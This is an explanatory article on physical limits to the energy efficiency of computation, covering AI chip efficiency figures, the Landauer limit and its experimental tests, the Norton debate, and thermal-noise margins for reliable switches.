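# Physical limits on the energy efficiency of computation, and whether large computations will stay expensive and visible

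## Energy per operation, and why a limit on it matters

The energy efficiency of a computer is the amount of computation it performs per unit of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* that it has improved roughly a quadrillion-fold since ENIAC, an American computer of 1946. Physics limits how much more efficient a given kind of machine can become. The limit matters because nobody can see a computation directly, but the energy it uses requires power lines and cooling plant that are visible and must be paid for. Much of the interest in the question comes from AI, where developers now use more than 10^26 operations to train the largest models.

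### How a chip turns electricity into heat

A digital chip represents each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a low or high voltage on a tiny wire. A transistor is a switch, and one such voltage controls whether current can flow through it. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit whose output depends on its inputs by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and takes about six transistors. Sixteen AND gates and a dozen small adding circuits make a multiplier for two 4-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in an efficient design for this multiplier.

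Scientific and AI software mostly works with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation in which some bits hold the significant digits and others hold the exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOPs. The circuitry behind one FLOP is much larger than a bare multiplier. The H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock ticks a second. Ho and colleagues divided the transistors by the number of 16-bit operations the chip completes in each tick and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. A 16-bit multiplier alone might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that part still has about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplier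 alone, because it also includes control logic and other circuitry.

Nearly all chips today use a transistor technology called CMOS. A CMOS logic gate produces a 1 by using one set of transistors to connect its output wire to the power supply, which charges the wire. It produces a 0 by using another set to connect the wire to ground, which drains the charge. If the wire and the transistors it feeds have capacitance C (the charge they hold per volt) and the supply has voltage V, charging them draws an energy of CV² from the supply. Half of this energy becomes heat in the resistance of the transistors during charging. The other half is stored until the gate next produces a 0, when it also becomes heat. Some current also leaks through transistors that are switched off, which adds heat without contributing to the computation.

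A chip doesn't lift a weight or charge a battery, so all the energy it uses becomes heat. A chip that draws 700 watts gives off 700 watts of heat, just as an electric heater of that rating does. In modern data centres, liquid coolant picks up this heat in metal plates and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

### Operations, joules, watts and seconds

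Efficiency in operations per joule (FLOP/J) connects the size of a computation to its energy and its power:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{FLOP/J}}, \qquad \text{power} = \frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{FLOP/J}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}}$$

A watt is one joule per second, so "operations per second per watt", the unit on many data sheets, is the same as FLOP/J.

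The H100 performs at most 989 trillion (about 10^15) operations a second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and draws 700 W. That is 1.4×10^12 operations per joule (FLOP/J), or about 0.7 picojoules (0.7×10^-12 J) per operation.

Ostrovsky gives 10^26 operations as the rough size of recent frontier training runs. At the H100's efficiency, a run of that size needs 7×10^13 J, or about 20 gigawatt-hours. A single H100 would take some 3,200 years to finish it. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs nearly 12,000 H100s, which together draw about 8 megawatts. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time and double the power, but the energy would stay the same. The energy a computation of a given size needs therefore depends only on efficiency, while the power also depends on how fast the computation runs.

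These figures are too low for a real run, because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data and because chips use only part of a data centre's power. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, point out that when a language model generates text, the chip fetches each of the model's weights from memory, uses it once and moves on, so it reaches only a fraction of its advertised speed. Training reuses data more, so it loses less speed this way. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributed about 40% of the power of AI data centres to the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. At that share, the site housing the 8 megawatts of chips would draw about 20 megawatts, before accounting for the time the arithmetic units spend waiting.

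### What the chips of late 2026 achieve

NVIDIA's newest accelerator, Rubin, is in full production. The following figures are based on NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet and the 1,800 W per GPU that NVIDIA assumes in its comparisons there. FP8 and FP4 refer to operations on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

| Number format | Peak speed per GPU (FLOP/s) | Efficiency at 1,800 W (FLOP/J) | Energy per operation |
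|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4×10^15 | 2.2×10^12 | 0.45 pJ |
| FP8 | 17.5×10^15 | 9.7×10^12 | 0.10 pJ |
| FP4 | 35×10^15 | 1.9×10^13 | 0.05 pJ |

NVIDIA's headline figure for the same chip is higher, at 50×10^15 operations a second at 4 bits. It relies on sparsity, which means the chip skips values close to zero. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the format as "2:4", meaning that two values in every group of four are skipped. The headline figure includes the skipped operations. The table uses dense figures, which exclude them.

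The GPU's power is less certain than its speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, its power rating has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which would lower every efficiency in the table by about a fifth. On its product page, NVIDIA also describes a whole site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 2,500 W per GPU including its share of everything else. That is 1.6×10^12 FLOP/J for FP16 and 1.4×10^13 for FP4. If the GPU itself takes 1,800 W of the 2,500, its share is over 70%, far above the 40% that Epoch AI found in existing data centres, so the site figure is probably best read as a target.

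Energy per operation depends heavily on precision, differing by a factor of almost nine between FP16 and FP4 on the same Rubin chip. Part of the reason is that a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the number of AND gates grows with the square of the number of bits, from 16 for 4-bit numbers to 256 for 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers also mean fewer bits to store and move across the chip, but those savings are only proportional to the reduction in bits. Cutting the bits to a quarter should therefore give a gain between 4 and 16, and Rubin falls in that range. But NVIDIA also chose how much of the chip to give to each format, so the ratio partly reflects what its customers want.

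Low-precision operations are less accurate, since four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Neural networks tolerate this surprisingly well, but many scientific simulations do not, so supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic. An efficiency figure is therefore of little use unless the precision is given.

### The pace of improvement

Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on the energy use of information technology, gave his name to the long-run trend. His original analysis, published in 2011, found that efficiency had doubled about every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) reports the slowdown he found when he later looked at the recent data separately. *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (Koomey, 2015) gives the figures usually quoted, a doubling about every 1.5 years in the half century before 2000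 and every 2.7 years since. The old rate multiplies efficiency by about 100 in a decade, and the newer one by about 13.

Koomey attributes the break to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2000, engineers could lower the voltage in proportion each time they shrank the transistors. Because a signal's energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, each generation saved a lot of energy. After that, the voltage became harder to lower.

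The trend is similar for supercomputers. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* found that their efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best entry in the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, rose from 4.5 to 65.39 billion operations per joule between late 2013 and 2023, with little progress in the last lists of that period.

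AI chips have done somewhat better. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that their efficiency at 16-bit operations doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about two. In September 2026, Zheng, Wang and colleagues estimated the trend in *To Store or To Regenerate?* as part of a model of the cost of storing AI-generated images. They found that the energy of an FP16 operation falls by about 31% a year, equivalent to a 45% yearly rise in efficiency. This is close to Epoch AI's 40%, but it is not an independent check because the chips were drawn from Epoch AI's hardware dataset. Measured at the lowest precision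 each chip supports, the energy per operation falls by 42% a year.

Comparing the individual chips makes the averages look less steady. The values below for the P100, A100 and B200 come from Zheng and colleagues; the other two follow from the calculations above.

| NVIDIA chip | Year | Dense FP16 efficiency (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07×10^12 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.8×10^12 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4×10^12 |
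| B200 | 2024 | 2.3×10^12 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2.2×10^12 |

Efficiency at 16 bits rose elevenfold in the first four years and about threefold in the next four, but did not rise from the B200 to Rubin. At 4 bits it did. NVIDIA says Rubin is four times as fast as the B200 in 4-bit training. At 1.8 times the power, that makes it a little over twice as efficient, after two years. This gain matches or slightly exceeds Epoch AI's 40% a year, though it would fall slightly below that rate if the Rubin GPU draws 2.3 kilowatts.

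NVIDIA evidently focused on the shorter formats, so the flat FP16 figure is not evidence of a physical limit. Still, the recent gains depend heavily on low precision, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. Future improvement will have to come from using less energy to switch and to move data, where the physical limits apply.

### Why a limit matters, and which limit

Several governments impose duties on developers whose models take more than a set number of operations to train, and since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. Such measures work only while a large computation needs scarce hardware and a lot of money and power. The hardware is scarce because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading chips, but control over it is already imperfect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent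 of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Power is a separate obstacle, and its size depends on efficiency. If chips became a thousand times as efficient as the H100, the 8-megawatt run described above would need 8 kilowatts, which an ordinary house can draw. If physics stops the improvement well before that, such a run will still need an industrial supply of electricity, whoever owns the chips.

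So a good deal depends on where the limit lies, and people use the word for three different things.

The most general limit applies to erasing information. Any machine that erases a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9×10^-21 J. Converting it to a limit in FLOP/J requires specifying how many bits each operation erases, and a suitable design can in principle reduce that number to zero. Present chips are far from the Landauer limit. An H100 uses about as much energy for one FP16 operation as the minimum needed to erase 250 million bits.

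A limit on a technology depends on more assumptions than a limit set by the laws of physics alone. A limit on CMOS assumes that the chip discards the energy of each signal, that signals must be distinguishable from random thermal motion, and that charge must travel along wires of some minimum length. Ho and colleagues used such assumptions to estimate that CMOS could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the H100. They excluded machines that recover signal energy, so such a machine could exceed their limit without violating any law of physics.

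The 2022 edition of the IRDS, an industry roadmap, forecasts the efficiency of the chips engineers expect to build up to 2037. Such forecasts depend on budgets, materials and manufacturing plans as much as on physics, and Ho and colleagues complain that the roadmap's forecasts lack a clear method or a range of uncertainty.

An estimated limit on energy efficiency can mislead if readers overlook which technology and numerical precision it applies to. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the technology of 2005 could reach at most about 10^10 FLOP/J at 64 bits. The best supercomputer of 2023 achieved more than six times that, which refutes the estimate only if the transistors of 2023 count as the same technology. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy floor of CMOS at around 0.1 picojoules per operation, without giving a precision, and concludes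 that progress is stalling. Rubin, an ordinary CMOS chip, already uses about half that energy per operation with 4-bit numbers.

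## Why erasing information releases heat

The Landauer limit comes from the logic of computing rather than from any particular hardware. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer argued that computers inevitably perform functions whose output does not determine their input. Each time a machine performs such a function, it loses information about its earlier state, and Landauer concluded that it must release heat, typically of the order of kT.

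### A memory made of one particle

The simplest memory for following the argument is a box that holds a single gas particle. The box stands in a room at temperature T, and a thin partition divides it into equal halves. A particle in the left half represents 0 and a particle in the right half represents 1. Erasing the bit means bringing the particle to the left half wherever it started, by a procedure that is the same in both cases:

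1. Pull out the partition, so that the particle wanders through the whole box.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle, which leaves the particle only the left half.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

Only the second step takes work. A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume from V₀ takes

$$W = \int_{V_0/2}^{V_0} \frac{kT}{V}\,dV = kT \ln 2.$$

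The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which the room holds constant, so all of the work ends up in the room as heat.

A cleverer procedure might conceivably do better, but the second law of thermodynamics rules this out. The entropy of a system is k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of microscopic states it could be in. If each half of the box offers Ω states, the memory has 2Ω possible states before the erasure and Ω afterwards, so its entropy changes by

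$$\Delta S = k\ln\Omega - k\ln 2\Omega = -k\ln 2.$$

Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q ≥ kT ln 2. The argument doesn't depend on pistons, so it applies equally to a bit stored as a magnet's direction or the charge on a wire.

The limit holds only if the same procedure must work whichever side the particle is on. Someone who knew that the particle was on the right could move it to the left by turning the box round on a frictionless surface, which in principle releases no heat. The philosophers James Ladyman and Katie Robertson, in *Going Round in Circles* (2014), use this example to show that the limit applies only to data unknown to whoever is erasing it. Knowledge of the particle's position is a second copy of the bit, and the information survives until someone erases that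 copy too.

Some bits contain less than a full bit of information. A memory that nearly always holds 0 leaves little to erase. The measure of this is the Shannon entropy H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The general form of the limit is

$$Q_{\min} = kT\ln 2\,\times (H_{\text{in}} - H_{\text{out}}).$$

### Gates that erase and gates that do not

A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Its input can be worked out from its output, so it erases nothing and the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the heat it releases. An AND gate does erase information. An output of 1 means that both inputs were 1, but an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10.

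If the four input pairs of an AND gate are equally likely, they carry 2 bits of information. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its Shannon entropy is 0.81 bits. If the machine discards the inputs, the gate erases 1.19 bits on average and must release at least 3.4×10⁻²¹ J of heat at room temperature. An AND gate that passes on both inputs along with its output erases nothing, which is the starting point for reversible computing.

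These are minimum values. A real CMOS NOT gate discards its signal energy just as an AND gate does, even though a NOT operation could in principle release no heat.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

For about fifty years, physicists could study the limit only through thought experiments, because no instrument could track such small amounts of energy. Antoine Bérut and colleagues made the first test in 2012. They used a laser to create two positions where a microscopic bead in a liquid tended to stay, like two dips in a surface. Molecules of the liquid jostle the bead at random, much as heat moves the particle in the box. By changing the shape of the dips, they made the bead end up in a chosen one, whichever it had started in. As they lengthened the cycle, the average heat released fell and levelled off at kT ln 2.

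Jun and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with smaller uncertainties. They used fluorescent particles 200 nanometres across and a feedback trap, which tracks a particle and applies electric forces that imitate the two dips. In 2016 Hong and colleagues tested a technology used to store data. They erased arrays of magnets less than 100 nanometres wide, each storing a bit in the direction of its magnetisation, and used reflected light to measure the energy loss. The result agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

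*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise test, using a mechanical bit made from a cantilever, a tiny springboard that vibrates 1,090 times a second in air. Heat alone makes its tip jitter by about a nanometre. A fast feedback loop adjusts an electric force so that the tip has two resting positions, separated by an energy barrier of 12.5 kT. To erase the bit, the loop merges the two positions, moves the merged one to the chosen side and then restores the barrier. When this takes about a fifth of a second, the work required matches kT ln 2 with an uncertainty of 1%.

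*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasures that appear to fall below the limit, taking 0.54 kT on average, or 78% of it. The experimenters had added a delay to the switching between the two positions, which cooled the bit below the temperature of its surroundings. The temperature in the formula is the bit's own, so a colder bit has a lower limit and the second law still holds. The feedback equipment does the work of keeping the bit cold, and the measured 0.54 kT does not include that work.

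### Why speed costs extra

All of these experiments approach the limit only when the erasure is slow. The main reason is friction. Suppose a bead has to travel a distance d through a liquid in time τ. The liquid resists with a force proportional to speed, γd/τ, so the work against friction is γd²/τ, and halving the time doubles it. The friction coefficient γ also determines how fast the bead diffuses, through D = kT/γ. Substituting this gives

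$$W \approx kT\left(\ln 2 + \frac{B}{\tau}\right), \qquad B \approx \frac{d^2}{D}.$$

B is roughly the time the bead would need to wander the distance d by random motion alone. Theorists have proved the 1/τ form for the best possible erasure of a heavily damped bit that ends in equilibrium. The heat varies from one erasure to the next, so the limit applies to the average. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes these fluctuations as significant in fast erasures.

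For the cantilever, Barros and colleagues found a B of 4.2 vibration periods, or about 4 milliseconds. Their formula gives an energy of about 1.1 kT for an erasure lasting 9 milliseconds, which is 60% above the limit.

The formula stops working for erasures shorter than about 2 milliseconds, because the cantilever has no time to pass its heat to the air. Erasure then squeezes a thermally isolated system into half its range, which doubles its temperature. The average energy of a vibrating cantilever is kT, so the doubling takes kT of work instead of 0.69 kT, and faster erasure takes still more. At these speeds, simple erasure sequences also begin to leave the bit in the wrong state. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to find better sequences. At 0.9 milliseconds, the learned sequence needed a quarter of the work of the simple one, and learned sequences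 failed at most 1% of the time.

Others have also reduced the extra heat from fast erasure by adjusting how the drive changes over time. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes an erasure in a quantum dot, a speck of semiconductor that holds either one extra electron or none. The experimenters raised the dot's energy at an uneven pace, chosen to minimise the heat. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh optimised magnetic pulses in 2026, but their results come from simulation.

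A 9-millisecond erasure takes over ten million times as long as a clock tick of an H100, which lasts about half a nanosecond. The limit may still be within reach of fast electronics, because B depends on the device. In *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of erasure with superconducting flux logic*, Saira, Matheny and colleagues (2020) erased bits held as magnetic flux in a superconducting circuit whose natural frequency is around 10 billion cycles a second. They recorded 100,000 erasures for each protocol, and the distribution of the work agreed with theory.

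Their circuit ran at half a degree above absolute zero, where kT ln 2 is 1/600 of its room-temperature value. But cooling a circuit doesn't lower the minimum heat released into the room, because even an ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T_cold must release Q × T_room/T_cold. For one erased bit, that minimum is kT_room ln 2, the same as for erasing the bit at room temperature.

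### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has long argued that the standard proofs of Landauer's result are wrong. He objects first to how they calculate the memory's entropy. The derivation above gave the particle 2Ω states before the erasure because nobody knew which half it was in. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) holds that the particle has only Ω states, whatever anyone knows, because the partition keeps it from reaching the other half. On this view, ignorance about a bit isn't thermodynamic entropy, so a reset can't release it as heat.

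Norton still derives a minimum of kT ln 2, but by a different argument. The laws of motion never compress two separate sets of microscopic states into the space of one. If erasing a 0 and erasing a 1 leave the memory and its surroundings in the same overall condition, that condition must include at least twice as many states as either starting point, so entropy rises by at least k ln 2. If the surroundings end up even slightly different in the two cases, a trace of the bit remains and Norton finds no minimum.

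His second complaint matters more for computing. On the scale of molecules, heat can undo a step as easily as it completes one. Norton relates the odds that a step stays completed to the entropy ΔS it creates:

$$\frac{P_{\text{completed}}}{P_{\text{undone}}} = e^{\Delta S/k}.$$

An erasure that creates k ln 2 of entropy has odds of 2 to 1 of being found complete, so at any moment there is a one in three chance that it is undone. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3k of entropy. In an earlier example, Norton uses 25 kT of energy, 36 times the Landauer limit, and gets odds of 7×10¹⁰ to 1. The argument applies to every molecular-scale step, including steps that erase nothing. If it is right, kT ln 2 is a minor part of a larger unavoidable dissipation, which logically reversible operations also require.

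Ladyman and Robertson have defended Landauer's result against both kinds of objection. The proof in question, which Ladyman and three colleagues published in 2007, is by contradiction. If a device could reset a bit while releasing less heat than the limit, coupling it to a one-particle gas would make a machine whose only effect is to reliably turn heat from a room into work, which the second law forbids.

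Norton answered that the steps used in this proof also allow erasure without heat, by detecting which half the particle is in and moving it if it is on the right. Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, objected that this makes a bit control an operation on itself, whereas a real device needs a separate bit to hold the result of the detection and must then reset that bit. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, replied that the process is physically possible and combines only steps that the proof allows, so it doesn't matter whether it counts as a controlled operation. Norton also argued that the framework fails in any case, because fluctuations disrupt the reversible steps it relies on.

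*Going Round in Circles* therefore addresses the fluctuations. Ladyman and Robertson argue that an outside force drives the steps of a computation, rather than random drift. Slow compression and slow expansion of a gas pass through the same states in opposite order, so the states alone can't determine which will occur. They add that Norton's argument doesn't depend on the system being small. It would therefore also apply to steam engines, which conflicts with ordinary thermodynamics, where reversible processes are a limit that real ones can approach. They accept that fluctuations may still prevent reversible processes at the smallest scales, and claim only that Norton hasn't shown this.

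Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, goes further and proves a version of the limit without neglecting fluctuations. If δ₀ and δ₁ are the average entropies created in erasing a 0 and a 1 by the same procedure, then

$$e^{-\delta_0/k} + e^{-\delta_1/k} \le 1.$$

If erasing either input adds the same entropy to the surroundings, the limit is k ln 2 for each, and a procedure that lowers the amount for one input raises it for the other. Myrvold also argues that a process can come arbitrarily close to reversible if it runs slowly enough. The limit applies to the average over many runs, and a single run may differ greatly from that average.

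The disagreement depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system. Myrvold treats the applied forces as given and leaves out their source, whereas Norton counts the energy needed to ensure that the whole process completes. The experiments favour Myrvold for the bit itself, since the cantilever's average work came within measurement error of the limit. They don't show how much energy the whole apparatus must use. Norton raised this objection to the 2012 experiment, and the lasers and electronics in such tests do use vastly more energy than the bit.

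The dispute does not matter for present chips, which use far more energy than either side's minimum. For a future machine that erases bits, a minimum of 25 kT instead of 0.69 kT would lower the maximum efficiency by a factor of about 36, though ordinary switches probably need tens of kT anyway to keep errors rare. The dispute matters most for reversible computers, which are supposed to use less than kT ln 2 per step and could not do so if Norton is right.

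### From erased bits to arithmetic

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, gives a simple estimate of how many bits an operation erases. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase about 3×10²⁰ bits, which gives 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J. That is about three million times the efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin at 8 bits.

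Forethought's figure includes only a small allowance for intermediate steps. A multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers has 64 AND gates, and a conventional circuit overwrites all their outputs at the next multiplication. With random inputs, each output carries 0.81 bits, so overwriting them one by one erases 52 bits, not counting the adders. Such a circuit could do at most 7×10¹⁸ multiplications per joule. Forethought's figure therefore already assumes a circuit that erases less information from intermediate results than today's circuits do. Forethought notes that reversible computing could exceed this figure.

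### What a whole task has to discard

Counting erasures per operation assumes that each operation throws something away. The second law requires payment only for the difference between what a machine starts with and what it ends with. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, apply this to fitting a straight line through the origin to n data points. The machine takes in n pairs of numbers, puts out one slope and erases the data:

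$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2\,\left[\,n\,H(X,Y) - H(\hat{W})\,\right],$$

where H(X,Y) is the information in one data point and H(Ŵ) the information in the slope. They deliberately ignore the cost of intermediate steps. With 1,000 points and 16-bit numbers, the data hold at most 32,000 bits, so the minimum is no more than about 9×10⁻¹⁷ J. The fit takes about four operations per point, which makes 8 bits per operation, close to Forethought's estimate.

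The agreement is specific to this task, because a line fit uses each number only a few times. A large language model performs on the order of 10¹¹ operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), so the choice of which bits to count makes an enormous difference. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, takes a model with 65 billion parameters and first counts 16 erased bits for every operation. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, count only the information in the token, which they put at 12 bits.

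Tkachenko also analyses an unbuilt machine, a network in which elastic elements tie each artificial neuron's value to the value determined by its inputs. For any input, exactly one arrangement leaves every element relaxed. Slowly changing the input moves the network from one relaxed arrangement to the next and takes no net work, even though it produces the same result as billions of multiplications. Nothing is erased, because the network never has two long-lived states available at once, as a stored bit does. At the fastest useful speed, friction dissipates about kT for each number in the network's widest layer.

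| What the estimate charges for | Energy per token (J) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Present hardware | about 1 to 2 | Tkachenko; Litowitz and colleagues |
| 16 erased bits at every operation | 10⁻⁸ | Tkachenko |
| Friction in the elastic network at full speed | 10⁻¹⁴ | Tkachenko |
| The 12 bits in the token | 3.4×10⁻²⁰ | Litowitz and colleagues |
| The elastic network, run infinitely slowly | 0 | Tkachenko |

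The figure from Litowitz and colleagues is hard to defend as a minimum, because the computation produces the 12 bits and Landauer's argument applies to information that is erased. The figure is better read as the energy needed to erase the token later.

Tkachenko's numbers come from a specific model, and simulations of a small network that recognises handwritten digits came within 4% of the friction it predicts. But the model leaves out attention, a central part of present language models, and the energy needed for control, reading out results and holding the parameters in place. In this model, training needs at least a few kT of energy per parameter. For a model with 671 billion parameters, that is about 10⁻⁸ J for the whole training run, compared with about 10⁵ J when counting the energy of erasures at every operation.

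Some machines have to produce entropy even if they erase nothing. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) studies devices that sort inputs into two classes by running a random process from a fixed starting state, with rates that depend on the input. If the process produces no entropy, the device is right only half the time. This doesn't contradict Tkachenko, whose computation without entropy production requires an operator to change the input infinitely slowly. Hasegawa's minimum is also small. If entropy builds up at a steady rate, the bound no longer excludes perfect accuracy once the total passes about 2.5k per classification.

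A limit per erased bit doesn't set a limit per task, because the number of erasures depends on the machine's design. A machine can keep its intermediate results instead of overwriting them, but it then needs more memory to hold them. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show that a machine already supplied with blank memory can record any amount of data while releasing as little heat as desired, though preparing that memory takes energy. They conclude that limits like Landauer's hold for machines that reuse their memory and return it to its starting state.

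A reversible computer can clear its intermediate results without erasing them by running its logic backwards. Landauer came to accept this, and his *Information is physical* (1991) states that a computer has no minimum energy use per step. Forethought's 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J is thus a ceiling for machines that discard about one 8-bit number per operation, and a machine that discards less could exceed it.

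## How thermal noise sets the energy of a reliable switch

A signal with only as much energy as the Landauer limit would be useless in a chip. Electrons move at random with a typical energy of kT, and this thermal noise can turn a weak 0 into a 1. Chips therefore need signals with much more energy than kT. CMOS discards a signal's energy whenever the signal changes, so the extra energy becomes heat.

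### How strong a signal has to be

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, reduce a switch to an electron in one of two wells, with an energy barrier of height E between them. As in the one-particle memory, the electron's position stores the bit. The chance that thermal motion carries the electron over the barrier is

$$p = \exp(-E/kT).$$

At E = kT ln 2 this chance is one half, so the electron's position no longer carries any information.

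A chip needs p to be tiny because thermal motion gets so many chances. Suppose that each of the H100's 80 billion transistors has one chance to fail in every clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks a second. Over a year of 3.2×10⁷ seconds, that makes

$$8\times10^{10} \times 1.83\times10^{9} \times 3.2\times10^{7} \approx 4.6\times10^{27}$$

chances of error. To expect fewer than one error, the barrier must exceed kT ln(4.6×10²⁷), which is about 64 kT or 2.6×10⁻¹⁹ J. This is some 90 times the Landauer limit. The result is not very sensitive to the assumptions, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of chances. Running a million such chips for a year adds 14 kT, and a thousand chances per tick instead of one adds 7 kT.

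Frank (2017), in *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, calls this rule conventional wisdom that nobody has proved in a general form. Other models of a switch do give different numbers. In a chip, the signal is a voltage on a wire, and thermal noise makes that voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where C is the capacitance. If 0 and 1 are the voltages 0 and V, and the next gate switches at V/2, an error requires a fluctuation of V/2. The chance of one is roughly exp(−CV²/8kT), so the energy stored on the wire must be

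$$\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2 \approx 4kT\,\ln(1/p).$$

That is four times the barrier estimate, or about 250 kT for the H100. *Noise-induced error rate as limiting factor for energy per operation* (Stein, 1977) gives nearly the same result, 3.9 kT ln(1/5A), for an idealised gate with error rate A. For a magnetic switch, *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) gives a minimum of about 2 kT ln(1/p). The thermal-noise limit is therefore tens of kT for a bare barrier and can reach a few hundred kT for a voltage on a wire.

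The wires in real chips operate far above this limit. Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, put the capacitances in the latest processes at 300 attofarads (3×10⁻¹⁶ F) or more. At 0.7 V, roughly the supply voltage of present processors, a 300-attofarad wire stores about 18,000 kT. Its thermal noise is less than 4 mV, but would have to reach 350 mV to cause an error. By the formula above, the wire would need only 84 mV to keep errors down to one a year, so thermal noise on the wires does not explain why chips run at 0.7 V.

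The margin is much smaller inside a transistor. Frank notes that in the industry's roadmap, the energy on the smallest transistor gates was heading for 40 to 80 kT, while the energy of a whole circuit node, including its wiring and the transistors it drives, would level off near 40,000 kT. The noise is also easy to measure at low voltages. Freitas and colleagues at Extropic, a company that wants to use noise for computing, built circuits that run on about 140 mV and amplify their own noise. Thermal fluctuations made up around 70% of the signal power they recorded.

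Predictions that noise would soon stop progress have failed before. In *End of Moore's law* (2002), the physicist Laszlo Kish warned that this could happen within six to eight years, as capacitances and voltages shrank and clock speeds rose. Instead, clock speeds levelled off at around 3 GHz and supply voltages almost stopped falling. In *Noise-based communication and computing* (2008), Kish acknowledged the change in clock speeds but maintained that chips still needed the same noise margin.

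### What tolerating errors would save

A designer who accepts more errors can use weaker signals, but this saves only a limited amount of energy because the energy needed depends on the logarithm of the error rate. The table shows the barrier formula applied to the H100.

| Errors on the whole chip | Barrier needed | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 64 kT | 92 |
| One a second | 46 kT | 67 |
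| One every clock tick | 25 kT | 36 |
| 80,000 every clock tick | 14 kT | 20 |
| Half of all transistors wrong | 0.7 kT | 1 |

Going from one error a year to one a second, about 30 million times as many, saves barely a quarter of the energy.

Correcting the errors takes energy too. The simplest method is to build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. The result is then wrong only if two copies fail together, so each copy needs a barrier of only 32 kT. But the three copies together need 97 kT, 50% more than one reliable circuit, and the voting circuit also needs energy. Five copies need 110 kT.

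Codes that protect many bits with a few extra ones are less wasteful. In *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*, Agarwal, Cook and colleagues (2016) looked for the combination of weaker signals and error correction that uses the least energy per operation. Their new correction methods have energy limits about half those of earlier approaches, though the overhead grows as devices shrink further. Kish thinks that once errors become frequent, keeping the devices larger takes less energy than correcting the errors.

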